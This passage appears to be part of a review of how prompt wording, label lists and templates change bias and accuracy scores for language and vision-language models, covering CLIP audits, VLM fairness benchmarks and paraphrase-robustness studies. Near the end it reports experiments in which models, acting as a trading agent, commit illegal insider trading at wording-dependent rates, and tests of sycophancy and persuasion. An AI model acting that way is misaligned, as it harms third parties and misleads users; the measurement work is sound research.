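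They also compared two ways of collecting 200 responses per model. The reference was each model's average score over 360 templates, which varied the task, the tone, the model's role and the point of view. When all 200 responses came from one randomly chosen template, the score differed from the reference by 10.6 points on average and put 20.6% of the pairs in the wrong order. When the researchers spread the responses at random over all the templates, the error fell to 1.9 points and the share of wrong pairs to 4.8%. Much of the error with one template comes from larger changes than rewording, since an instruction to sound indignant or to answer as a military expert may well change the bias itself. The reference also depends on which templates the researchers chose. Still, the comparison shows that varying the templates can greatly improve a bias score without collecting more responses.

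In the Bangladeshi test, GPT-4.1-mini was more biased than Gemini 2.5 Flash under every wording in both languages, though the gap was only 0.001 in Bangla under the second wording. Qwen3-8B was the least biased of the three models in Bangla under the first wording but the most biased under the second. Gomes and colleagues ran most of Qwen3-8B's later tests on a different computing service, so the wording may not be the only cause of its change in rank. GPT-4.1-mini was less biased in Bangla than in English under the first two wordings and more biased under the third.

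Even a ranking that is stable within one test may not hold on another test of the same bias. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2024) compared three tests in *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?* In each test, a model continues a sentence about a social group and a classifier rates how toxic the continuation is. Across ten older models, the correlation between tests was only 0.3 for gender bias and 0.18 for religious bias.

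They give six reasons for the disagreement. The tests' prompts differ in grammatical structure, word choice, the kind of source they come from, and how provocative they are. The tests also differ in how they turn a response into a number and in which groups they include. For gender, one test covers only American actors and actresses, while another includes transgender and non-binary people. The last two reasons are not really about prompt sensitivity, because tests that cover different groups or count different harms measure different things.

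Zayed and colleagues raised the correlations to 0.90 and 0.98 by adding paraphrases to each test. But they searched combinations of 15 paraphrases for the ones that made the tests agree best. There are 6,435 ways to choose seven paraphrases out of 15, so for two tests there are more than 41 million pairs of combinations. With only ten models, some pairs will agree closely by chance. The correlation averaged over all combinations did not improve in the same way. The high figures therefore show that researchers can find prompts on which the tests agree, which is much weaker evidence than agreement on prompts chosen in advance.

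## Do bias audits of vision-language models survive a change of labels or wording?

Changing the list of labels can overturn the result of a bias audit, even when every caption keeps the same form. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) reports that CLIP put 35.0% of children aged three to nine into offensive classes, a higher share than for any older group. Adding the label "child" cut the share to 4.3%, lower than for any older group. Small changes to the words around a label seem to matter much less for CLIP, but there is little direct evidence. For newer models that answer questions about images, rewording usually changes the gap between groups by a few points, though in one case the gap changed by 22 points.

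### OpenAI's audit of CLIP

Agarwal and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had CLIP sort 10,000 portraits into 21 classes. The portraits came from FairFace, a dataset of faces labeled by race, gender and age. Fourteen of the classes combined one of FairFace's seven racial categories with a gender. Three referred to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"), and four were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan". The crime and animal labels demean anyone they are applied to, and the researchers tested whether CLIP applied them to some groups more than to others.

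| Group | Share in crime-related classes | Share in non-human classes |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP also put 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women into crime-related classes.

Which group fares worst depends on the choice of labels. Black people fare worst in the non-human column, with almost twice the share of the next group, while White and Indian people fare worst in the crime column. The difference that made the audit well known disappears if we add the two columns to get a single rate of offensive labels, which is 32.0% for Indian, 30.8% for Black and 30.4% for White people.

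Agarwal and colleagues give a confidence interval of 12.6% to 16.4% for the share of portraits of Black people classified as non-human. The interval accounts for sampling variation in the portraits but not for the choice of labels, which can change the share much more.

### What one extra label did

People under 20 had the highest rates in both kinds of offensive class, so the researchers repeated the test with "child" as a 22nd label. The table shows the share of each age group in the crime-related and non-human classes together.

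| Age | Original labels | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

With the original labels, the model assigned teenagers to an offensive class almost twice as often as people in their twenties. When "child" was added to the labels, the two groups had nearly the same rate.

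No template changed in this experiment, and neither did CLIP's similarity scores for the original 21 labels. The results changed because a classifier reports only the winner. Let *H* be the set of offensive labels and *K* the set of all the others. The share of a group *g* that ends up in an offensive class is

$$\text{share}_g = \frac{\text{number of images } x \text{ in } g \text{ with } \max_{h \in H} \cos(x,h) > \max_{k \in K} \cos(x,k)}{\text{number of images in } g}$$

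Suppose a boy's portrait has a similarity of 0.23 with "thief" and 0.22 with "white man". CLIP labels him a thief. If "child" scores 0.24, adding it to the list changes his label to "child". Adding a harmless label cannot raise the offensive share, and adding an offensive one cannot lower it. All eight shares in the table fell, consistent with the formula.

The original result for children arose partly because the list had no good label for them. "White man" describes a seven-year-old poorly, so a bad label could win with only a modest score.

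The adult figures barely moved, but "child" is not a label that would attract adults, so this stability doesn't make the figures more trustworthy. A harmless label that suited adults, such as "person", might have lowered those figures too. Agarwal and colleagues tried only one extra label and report its effect by age, not race, so their results don't show whether the racial differences would remain with that label added.

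Longer lists also lower accuracy. When the same researchers asked CLIP to identify celebrities, it was right 59.2% of the time with 100 names to choose from and 43.3% with 1,000.

### Cut-offs add another choice

Some applications attach several labels to an image, so the evaluator also has to decide how high a label must score to count. Agarwal and colleagues compared two cut-offs for a label's probability, 4% and 0.5%, using photographs of members of the US Congress and 300 occupations as labels. At 4%, the leading labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

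An equal split among 300 labels would give each 0.33%, so the lower cut-off admits labels that CLIP hardly favours. Even when a new label doesn't score highest, it takes some probability from the others and can push them below the cut-off.

The researchers also used labels that commercial image-recognition services had returned for the same photographs. At a 4% cut-off, CLIP attached words for hair and appearance more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. At 0.5%, the labels most typical of men also included words for appearance, such as "suit" and "tie". The claim that CLIP describes women by their looks and men by their jobs is therefore better supported at 4% than at 0.5%.

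### Neutral captions and captions that name a group

Separately, CLIP does not treat a neutral caption the same way for everyone. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) compared "a photo of a person" with captions that name a race, such as "a photo of a white person". For each face, they checked which caption CLIP scored higher. The table shows how often it was the neutral one in three collections of faces. CausalFace contains synthetic faces, and the other two contain real photographs.

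| Faces | CausalFace | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 51.2% | 54.1% | 32.6% |
| Black | 1.0% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Asian | 0.1% | 3.9% | 4.1% |

CLIP almost always matched Black and Asian faces to the specific caption, but it often matched White faces to "person". An auditor would therefore need to include "person" in a list of racial labels to find that CLIP applies this generic label mainly to White people.

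The finding may also help explain why so many White portraits fell into the crime-related classes in OpenAI's audit. If CLIP matches the word "white" only weakly to White faces, an offensive label can more easily outscore it. This is a conjecture, since Hausladen and colleagues used a smaller CLIP model and other captions. CLIP's placement of so many Black people in non-human classes is more worrying than the crime result, because this explanation can't account for it. The label that named their race should have scored high.

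Neutral captions also matter when an audit compares raw similarity scores. Hausladen and colleagues measured how close each face lay to captions with positive traits, such as "friendly" or "competent". On average, Asian faces scored highest and Black faces lowest. But Asian women also had the highest similarity to the neutral caption and Black men the lowest, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with the traits. The researchers therefore subtract the neutral score:

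$$\Delta(x, d) = \text{average over templates } t \text{ of } \big[\cos(x,\, t(d)) - \cos(x,\, t(\varnothing))\big]$$

where *d* is the trait and *t*(∅) is the template without a trait. The idea is close to contextual calibration for language models. For any one face and template, the correction takes the same amount off every trait, so it cannot change which trait scores highest. It changes only comparisons between people, which are what a bias audit is about.

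They averaged over four templates, including "A photo of a <adjective> person." and "This is a <adjective> person." The published scores do not show how much the results varied between templates.

### Does the wording of the caption matter for CLIP?

*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) reports one of the larger audits of contrastive models. It compares CLIP with versions of OpenCLIP that differ in size and training data, using the labels from OpenAI's audit and traits in the frame "a photo of a <trait> person". The main results use fixed captions. Some charts show 95% confidence intervals computed by repeatedly resampling the images, so the intervals reflect variation in the sample of images but not the effect of wording.

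One of their models is the same size of CLIP that Agarwal and colleagues used. On FairFace, it put 13% of the portraits into crime-related classes, in line with OpenAI's figures for men and women. But it did not reproduce the original audit's best-known result, the assignment of portraits to non-human classes. That share rounds to 0%, where OpenAI found 4.9%. The cause is unclear, because the two studies used different selections of portraits and may have worded their captions or compared the labels differently.

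Al Sahili and colleagues tested two other templates in an appendix, "an image of a {label}" and "portrait of a {label}". They subtracted each face's similarity to negative captions from its similarity to positive ones and averaged the differences over all the faces. Changing the template moved these averages by 0.006 to 0.017 and did not change the order of the six models. The paper describes the largest changes as about 5% of the effects it discusses, but the changes were between 10% and 26% of the averages in the same table.

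A larger problem is that an average over everyone doesn't measure bias between groups. If a new template raised the score by 0.02 for men and lowered it by 0.02 for women, the gap would change by 0.04, but the average over equal numbers of each would stay the same. The test therefore gives some assurance about the models' overall tendencies but little about differences between groups.

Those differences may be more fragile because of how Al Sahili and colleagues calculate them. Their main bias score is the relative difference between two groups' rates:

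$$\text{skew} = \frac{p_{\text{higher}} - p_{\text{lower}}}{p_{\text{lower}}}$$

If CLIP labels 4% of one group and 2% of another as criminal, the skew is 1. If a new caption lowers the second rate to 1%, the skew rises to 3, although only one person in a hundred in that group has changed class. Most of the models in the study put between 3% and 8% of people into crime-related classes, so similarly small changes could greatly alter their measured skew.

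The study also shows that changing only the caption embeddings can strongly affect such scores. One correction it tests, Bias Prompts, leaves the images and the image encoder unchanged and removes from the caption embeddings the directions that distinguish, for example, "male" from "female". For the larger CLIP model on FairFace, this cut the racial skew in crime labels from 5.28 to 0.98, but it raised the gender skew from 0.23 to 1.09 and the share of people given crime labels from 13% to 30%. This is a much bigger change than a paraphrase, but it means that stable scores under three similar templates don't show that bias scores are insensitive to captions in general.

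Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues (2025), in *PRSM*, tested a wider range of wordings. They used CLIP to search for images with captions such as "A photo of a young female academic" and checked how many of the top 100 images stayed the same when the caption changed.

| Change to the caption | All captions | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an image of" to "a picture of" | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| Removing "an image of" | 79% | 80% | 80% |
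| Synonym for the first attribute ("young") | 70% | 72% | 72% |
| Synonym for the second attribute ("female") | 74% | 79% | 75% |
| Synonyms for both attributes | 63% | 68% | 65% |
| Free paraphrase by a language model | 64% | 67% | 69% |

The opening words, which Al Sahili and colleagues varied, matter least. Free paraphrases replaced about 36 of the top 100 images. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the synonyms may not mean quite the same thing, so part of the change in the synonym rows could be justified.

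They also report a rank correlation of less than 0.04 between the complete lists of images, which would mean that the two orders are almost unrelated. This is hard to reconcile with the overlaps, because two unrelated orders of 10,000 images would share, on average, only one of their top 100, not 64 or 89. The correlations may come from a calculation error and shouldn't be used as evidence.

The overlaps measure how stable a search is, not how biased it is, but they limit how much a bias score can change. If 89 of the top 100 images stay the same, the share of men in the top 100 can change by at most 11 percentage points. With an overlap of 64, it could change by up to 36 points, or not at all if the new images show the same mix of people as the ones they replace. The overlaps for male and female captions differ by at most four points, and neither is consistently higher, which is weak support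 for the paper's warning that paraphrasing may amplify bias.

Neither study rewords the captions freely and measures the gap between groups each time, which would be the most relevant test. CLIP's accuracy on satellite images can change by ten points depending on the template, so it would be unwise to assume that its bias scores are more stable.

### Generative vision-language models

The evidence is more direct for models that answer questions about images. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested four such models from 2024 and early 2025 with three wordings of each question. They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between images of men and images of women. One task was to say whether the person in a celebrity portrait from the CelebA dataset has wavy hair.

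| Model | Original question | First rewording | Second rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 13.0 | 12.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 25.3 | 31.3 | 32.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.8 | 3.9 | 23.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 9.6 | 10.2 | unusable answers |

On two other tasks, naming a person's race and saying whether a face is visible, each model's gap varied by 0.6 to 3.5 points across the three wordings. Tan and colleagues conclude that the results are broadly consistent apart from a few extreme cases, such as Qwen2.5-VL on CelebA. Gemma 3 is a much more extreme case. Its gap is 11 points smaller than LLaVA's with the original question but 15 points larger with the second rewording, so which of the two models looks fairer depends on the wording.

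The second rewording was also ambiguous, because it told the model to classify hair as wavy or non-wavy and then output "Yes" or "No" without saying which answer meant wavy. This may be why Llama 3.2 often failed to give a usable answer.

Gemma's scores suggest what went wrong. The second rewording left its accuracy for the worse-off gender at 65% but raised it for the other from 67% to 89%. The difference between men and women in the share of "yes" answers, however, shrank from 27 points to 7. The new wording therefore made Gemma much less fair in its accuracy but fairer in how often it answered "yes" for each gender.

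Both changes could happen if the model answered "no" more often. In this dataset, wavy hair is much more common in one gender than the other, so a model that always answers "no" is right more often about the gender that rarely has it. Qwen2.5-VL tended to answer "yes" instead. With the first rewording, it was right about only 33% of the pictures, roughly the score of a model that always answers "yes". Most of its 31-point gap therefore reflects who has wavy hair in the dataset, not a difference in how well the model recognizes wavy hair in men and women.

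The same thing happened to CLIP in this benchmark when it classified whether a face was visible, using one fixed pair of captions. Its accuracy was 33%, which matches the share of pictures with a visible face. Its "yes" answers were almost equally common for men and women because it gave almost everyone the same answer.

The gender gap can also stay stable while accuracy falls sharply. When Llama 3.2 classified people by race, its accuracy was 52%, 31% and 41% under the three wordings, but its gender gap stayed between 3.8 and 4.7 points. The published gaps have no sign, so readers can't tell whether the same gender was worse off each time.

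Asking for a free description instead of a choice from a list had a larger effect. Llama 3.2 had answered the multiple-choice question about race, but when Tan and colleagues asked it to describe a person's ethnic background, the 11-billion-parameter version refused in 81% of cases and the 90-billion version in 95%, which left too few answers to measure a gap.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Fairness in Large Vision-Language Models Across Diverse Demographic Attributes and Prompts*, tested open and commercial models with direct and single-choice questions and found unfairness between demographic groups with both. This suggests that the problem is not an artefact of one question format. It does not show that bias scores are stable, since a gap can persist while its size or the ranking of the models changes.

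### Faces, lighting and backgrounds

Even when the wording stays fixed, differences between images that are unrelated to race or gender can change a bias score. Hausladen and colleagues studied this with CausalFace, a set of synthetic images that vary one feature at a time. They found that changing facial expression moved CLIP's trait scores more than changing age did. The effects of lighting and age did not differ clearly in size (*p* = 0.06).

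Facial expression could reverse a result. Among the six combinations of race and gender, Black women had the lowest competence scores when they frowned and the highest when they smiled broadly. An auditor could therefore conclude that CLIP underrates Black women if most faces in the photographs are unsmiling, or that it overrates them if most are smiling. Neither FairFace nor UTKFace records expressions, and Hausladen and colleagues could not see the patterns for Black women clearly in those datasets.

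Image backgrounds may have a similar influence. Al Sahili and colleagues ran the same probes on FairFace, which shows only cropped faces, and on PATA, which shows people in 24 kinds of scene, such as offices and laboratories. For the smaller OpenCLIP model trained on 400 million pairs, the gender skew in crime labels was 0.45 on FairFace and 1.86 on PATA. For the larger model, training on two billion pairs instead of 400 million raised this skew from 2.18 to 2.65 on FairFace but lowered it from 3.10 to 1.24 on PATA. The paper's conclusion that more of this data makes OpenCLIP more biased therefore does not hold for the larger model's crime-label skew on PATA. The two datasets also show different people, so backgrounds are only one possible cause of the difference.

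A test with birds isolates the background better. The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds that its makers cut out and pasted onto pictures of land or water, and the model has to say whether each is a waterbird or a landbird. Tan and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy differed by 7 points between the two backgrounds. The differences for some generative models were much larger, but they depended on the prompt:

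| Model | Gap, fixed choice | Gap, free description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 27.6 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 28.6 | 2.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 3.2 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 2.3 | 1.8 |

For the free descriptions, a program searched the text for species names and similar words. Three of the models relied on the background much less when describing the bird than when choosing between two labels, while LLaVA relied on it more. The test used birds rather than social groups, and switching to free description changes the scoring rule as well as the prompt. Still, an auditor checking whether a gap comes from the people in the pictures or the scenes behind them could get a different answer with each kind of question.

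## Does a score describe the model, or the model with its prompt?

A score from one prompt describes the model together with that prompt. It can still support a claim about the model, but the evaluator first has to decide what the score should estimate. Which of two models is better can depend on whether we compare them on their best prompts, on prompts ordinary users write, or on prompts that happen to work badly.

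### Four quantities that a score can estimate

Suppose an evaluator tests two models with five prompts that all set the same task. The scores below are invented accuracies in percent.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Best | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 71 | 74 | 62 | 70 | 73 | 74 | 70 | 62 |
| Model B | 69 | 70 | 68 | 69 | 69 | 70 | 69 | 68 |

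As Mizrahi and colleagues suggested, different users need different scores. A developer who will pick one prompt should choose model A, which has the higher best score. A company whose customers write their own prompts needs the average score, and A leads by one point. Anyone who needs the classifier to work with any wording should compare the worst scores, where B leads by six points. A researcher who compares the models with one fixed prompt will find B ahead if it is prompt 3 and A ahead if it is any of the other four. All of these results are correct, but none is the model's "true" accuracy.

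Luck inflates the best score and can also determine which prompt ranks first. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed with the evaluation conditions, especially when the test budget was small.

A model's average score depends on how often users write each prompt, and the table weights all five equally. If more than about 31% of users wrote something like prompt 3, with the rest spread evenly over the other four, B would have the higher average.

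A model's worst score can be far below its best. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an extreme case from the older literature, in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and about 55% with its best. Either score alone would mislead a user, since the worst makes the model look useless and the best hides how far performance can fall with another prompt.

Published rankings also depend on whether models are scored with a fixed prompt or with their best prompt. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compared six models under the fixed prompts of HELM, a collection of benchmarks, and under the best-performing of several prompting methods. Average accuracy was 6% higher with the best prompts, and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks.

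### The same choice for single questions

Evaluators can also measure performance under the best, average and worst wording separately for each question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Question, Different Answers* with 13 models and four sets of factual and mathematical questions. They used GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase each question several times, and set the models to give the same answer whenever they received the same text, so random variation between runs should have little effect. The models gave free-form answers, so these are not classification results, but the same measures can be used for classifiers.

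Expected accuracy is the average accuracy over all paraphrases. Any-paraphrase accuracy counts a question as correct if the model gets at least one paraphrase right, and strict accuracy only if it gets them all right. The table shows the results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model | Original wording | Expected | Any paraphrase | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
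| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 85.7 | 58.5 |
| Qwen-3 14B, with reasoning | 76.1 | 74.3 | 78.8 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 55.8 | 72.2 | 40.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3 | 51.0 | 69.0 | 29.8 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 47.4 | 49.9 | 68.3 | 31.9 |

Accuracy on the original wording differs from the expected accuracy by less than three points for all five models, but it is a poor guide to the other two columns. GPT-4.1 answers about three quarters of the questions correctly in their original form, but is correct on every paraphrase for only 58.5% of them.

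GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3 14B score equally well on the original questions, but GPT-4.1 is 6.9 points ahead on any-paraphrase accuracy and 6.3 points behind on strict accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because the two results come from partly different sets of questions, 405 for GPT-4.1 and 293 for Qwen. GPT-3.5 is also ahead of Qwen-3 8B on expected and any-paraphrase accuracy but behind on strict accuracy. Those gaps are only 0.7 to 2.1 points on about 400 questions, so chance could easily explain them.

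Strict accuracy is a harsher measure than the worst-prompt score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two templates and makes ten mistakes with each, on different questions. It scores 90% with both templates, so its best and worst scores are the same. But it gets only 80 questions right with both templates, and all 100 right with at least one. For any set of templates,

$$\text{strict} \le \text{worst prompt} \le \text{average} \le \text{best prompt} \le \text{any}$$

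Strict accuracy also falls as the number of paraphrases grows. A model that gets each wording right 95% of the time, independently of the others, has a strict accuracy of 81% over four paraphrases and 66% over eight. Two strict scores are comparable only if they come from about the same number of paraphrases.

Faghih and colleagues treat any-paraphrase accuracy as a measure of what the model knows, since an obscure fact is hard to guess. This doesn't work for a classifier with a short list of labels. Over eight tries, random guessing gives at least one correct answer 99.6% of the time with two labels and 90% of the time with four. For zero-shot classifiers, the accuracy of the best single prompt is a much safer sign of what the model can do.

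### Capabilities and tendencies

One successful prompt is enough to show that a model has a capability, provided that the prompt doesn't reveal the answers and the score is well above chance. For example, Hyper3-CLIP's 42% with the photo prompt shows a capability even though the model scored 3% with the terse prompts. Failure with one prompt is much weaker evidence that a capability is missing, because another prompt might succeed.

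This reasoning does not hold for biases and other tendencies. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A model that is too cautious takes the $10, and a reckless one takes the chance of $500. More skill at arithmetic would always help here, but more caution would help only until the model became cautious enough to take the $10.

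They express this with two curves for the probability of success on a task:

$$P_{\text{capability}} = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

$$P_{\text{tendency}} = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(u - \theta)\big)$$

Here *σ* is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and *θ* is the model's level of the capability or tendency. The task has difficulty *b* and an acceptable range for the tendency from *l* to *u*. The number *a* sets how steep the curves are, and *A* scales the peak of the second curve to 1. The capability curve only rises as *θ* increases, while the tendency curve rises, levels off and then falls.

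For a capability, "the best prompt" therefore naturally means the one with the highest score, but a tendency has no obvious best prompt. A developer could look for the wording that makes a model appear least biased, for example by encouraging it to answer "unknown", and an auditor could look for the wording that makes it appear most biased. Neither search shows how the model usually behaves. The difference also matters for policy, since *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) counts the EU's AI Code of Practice among the sources that call for evaluators to consider tendencies as well as capabilities.

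One prompt can show that a model is able to misbehave, but not how often it does. In *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior*, Aithos gave seven models a scenario in which an AI trading agent can save its company by illegal insider trading, and ran each of 36 versions 300 times. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of illegal trades varied by 88.7 percentage points across the versions. Changing the company's name from "Meridian Partners" to "Phoenix Asset Management" raised the rate from 43.0% to 88.3%. The standard error for each version is at most three points, so random variation can't explain such differences. A reported rate of 43% would therefore describe Llama 3.3 only when the company is called "Meridian Partners".

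The GPT and Claude models in the same experiment refused under all 36 versions. This is better evidence of a stable tendency than refusal under one wording, mostly because of the number of versions rather than the thousands of runs. If the versions were a random sample of all similar wordings, up to about 8% of wordings could still cause misbehaviour, at 95% confidence. Running each version 3,000 times instead of 300 would hardly change that limit.

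### Tests that found no pattern, or no change

A small team spent five days in 2026 on a broader study of how rewording prompts affects misalignment tests. The study covered 14 models and three tests, which measured honesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The team used GPT-4o-mini to produce 26 variations of the prompts, from typing errors and changed formatting to changes of tone and framing. They expected more capable models to be less sensitive, and changes of tone or framing to have larger effects than typing errors. Neither pattern appeared, and most effects differed from model to model and test to test.

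Presenting the situation as hypothetical consistently made the models more sycophantic. The effect was larger in less capable models, although a few weak Llama models accounted for most of that trend. In the sycophancy test, almost every model varied more across different versions of the prompt than across repeats of the original. The evidence for this was weaker in the other two tests.

The failure to find patterns is only weak evidence that none exist. The honesty and persuasion tests each used two basic prompts, and the team ran each variation four times, so a model's score for one variation came from eight answers. One answer changes that score by 12.5 percentage points, and the standard error is about 18 points when the score is near 50%. Many of the original scores were also close to 0 or 1, so they had little room to move in one direction. The consistent effect of hypothetical framing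 also deserves some caution, because the team looked at dozens of combinations of test and variation.

A larger test found that one tendency held up when prompts were reworded. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studies how often models put the protection of one subject ahead of the consequences of a decision. It compared 262 prompts with paraphrases of them on four models, running each paraphrase four times, and found no statistically reliable shift. This is much stronger evidence than a null result from two or three prompts. The paper rightly limits its conclusion to the kind of rewrites it tested, because some other tendencies change easily with the prompt. Oh and Demberg found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that earlier results on models' moral judgements depended heavily on the prompt and on how the options were presented.

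### The case for one shared prompt

Many researchers avoid choosing among prompts by giving every model the same one. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) explicitly defend this practice in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*. They study which parts of an image a generative vision-language model relies on. In one test, the left half of a picture shows one object and the right half another, and the model chooses the best description from 16 class names. The left bias is the share of answers that name the left object, among answers that name either object.

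One model, Qwen3.5-9B, was retested with ten neutral prompts, which combined five questions with two ways of asking for the answer. Its left bias ranged from 50.7% to 68.6% across the prompts. Its preference for the upper object in a similar test ranged from 61.1% to 78.9%, and its preference for a pictured object over a word written across it from 68.8% to 99.0%. Its accuracy hardly changed, because it nearly always named something that was in the picture.

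Gavrikov and colleagues still prefer a single prompt. They argue that with one prompt, differences between models come from the models and not from the prompt, that real users ask one question instead of a set of paraphrases, and that averaging across prompts would hide variation that is itself a property of the model.

The argument about comparisons works if a prompt helps or harms all models equally. To see when it fails, we can split the score of model *m* under prompt *p* into four parts:

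$$s_{m,p} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + \gamma_{m,p}$$

Here *μ* is the overall average, *α* the model's general advantage, *β* the prompt's general effect, and *γ* how well this prompt suits this particular model. If we subtract one model's score from another's under the same prompt, *β* cancels and *γ* does not:

$$s_{A,p} - s_{B,p} = (\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (\gamma_{A,p} - \gamma_{B,p})$$

Across the five prompts in the table, A scores one point higher than B on average. Prompt 3 lowers the two models' scores by an average of 4.5 points, and this shared drop doesn't affect the difference between them. But the prompt also shifts the difference seven points in B's favor, so B scores six points higher than A on it, even though both models received the same text.

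The evidence suggests that *γ* is often large. Sclar and colleagues found that the formats that work well for one language model correlate only weakly with those that work well for another. *The language of prompting* (2023) likewise found that good prompts did not carry over between models or datasets. Among models that take images, *Promptception* (2025) reports that open and commercial models respond to different kinds of prompt change.

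The ten-prompt experiment tested only Qwen3.5-9B, so it can't show whether the default prompt affected some models' left bias more than others'. With the default prompt, the left bias was 47.2% for InternVL3.5-8B, 53.3% for Qwen3.5-9B, 61.9% for Gemma-4-E4B and 72.2% for Gemma-4-12B. Qwen's left bias varied by 17.9 points across the ten prompts, almost as much as the 18.9-point gap between Qwen and Gemma-4-12B with the default prompt. With the wording "Classify the image into one of the following categories", Qwen reached 68.6%, above Gemma-4-E4B's score with the default prompt. Gemma-4-E4B might have risen just as much with that wording, but it wasn't tested, so the order of these two models is known only for the default prompt.

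The argument about users supports a different conclusion from the one Gavrikov and colleagues draw. Each user asks only one question, but users word it differently, so their experience as a group is the average over their prompts. Averaging can hide variation, but testing with a single prompt hides it completely. Gavrikov and colleagues avoid this by publishing the ten-prompt results for Qwen in an appendix.

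Their defence is strongest for effects that are large or barely depend on the wording. The preference for foreground over background varied by at most 4.5 points over the ten prompts, so one prompt is probably enough to measure it. Gavrikov and colleagues also note that no wording reversed the direction of any bias. For the left bias, this is weak evidence, because the standard error with 1,680 pictures is about 1.2 points, which makes the lowest value, 50.7%, indistinguishable from no bias. Changing the list of options did reverse the left bias. When the list contained only the two objects in the picture instead of all 16 classes, 53.3% in favour of the left became 53.3% in favour of the right.

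### Which rewordings should count?

All of these quantities except the score with one fixed prompt depend on which rewordings the evaluator includes. If prompt 3 in the table specifies a slightly different task and is dropped, A's worst score is 70 and B's is 69. A then leads on the best, average and worst scores, so any case for B depends on prompt 3 belonging in the set.

Researchers often ask a language model for paraphrases under strict rules and then check them. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) required five paraphrases that kept the meaning, avoided negations and left questions as questions, and dropped the few faulty ones. Such rules can still let through changes that matter. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), a school question asks which two terms people use to describe weather, and a paraphrase changed the option "wind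 direction and amount of erosion" to "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The facts are the same, but both annotators objected that the question asks for two terms and the new option gives none.

Faghih and colleagues used more checks on their paraphrases than most studies do. They discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, had a language model judge whether both versions asked for the same information, and used a second program to test whether each version implied the other. Five people then judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 98.0% of the TruthfulQA pairs and 92.4% of the pairs from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

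These are good rates for single paraphrases, but the errors add up when a question has several. If 2% of paraphrases are faulty and each question has eight, about 15% of questions will have at least one faulty paraphrase. If 7.6% are faulty, 47% of questions will. One faulty paraphrase can make a model fail the strict measure, but it barely affects the average.

A stricter check on GSM8K shows that this matters most for strong models. Faghih and colleagues also had GPT-5 approve each paraphrase, then counted how often a model was right on the original question but usually wrong on its paraphrases, or the reverse. The share of such questions hardly changed for Llama 3 8B, from 13.7% to 13.1%, but fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. They conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the check is, which is convincing for the weaker models. For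 the two stronger models, the stricter check removed between a third and a half of the apparent instability on this benchmark, though that amounts to only a dozen or so questions per model.

For tests of tendencies, it is harder to say what a rewording has to preserve. In the insider-trading scenario of Aithos, one message has a tip from "a reliable source" that the stock "will skyrocket". In a rewritten version, the tip comes from "a contact" and the stock "should jump significantly". The trade is illegal in both versions, so the rewording is admissible if it only has to leave the right decision unchanged. It is not admissible if it has to leave the situation unchanged, because the second tip is less certain and so less tempting. Changing the company name meets both standards, so the 45-point difference between two names is more troubling. Hypothetical framing arguably meets neither, since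 advice about an imaginary case can reasonably differ from advice about a real one.

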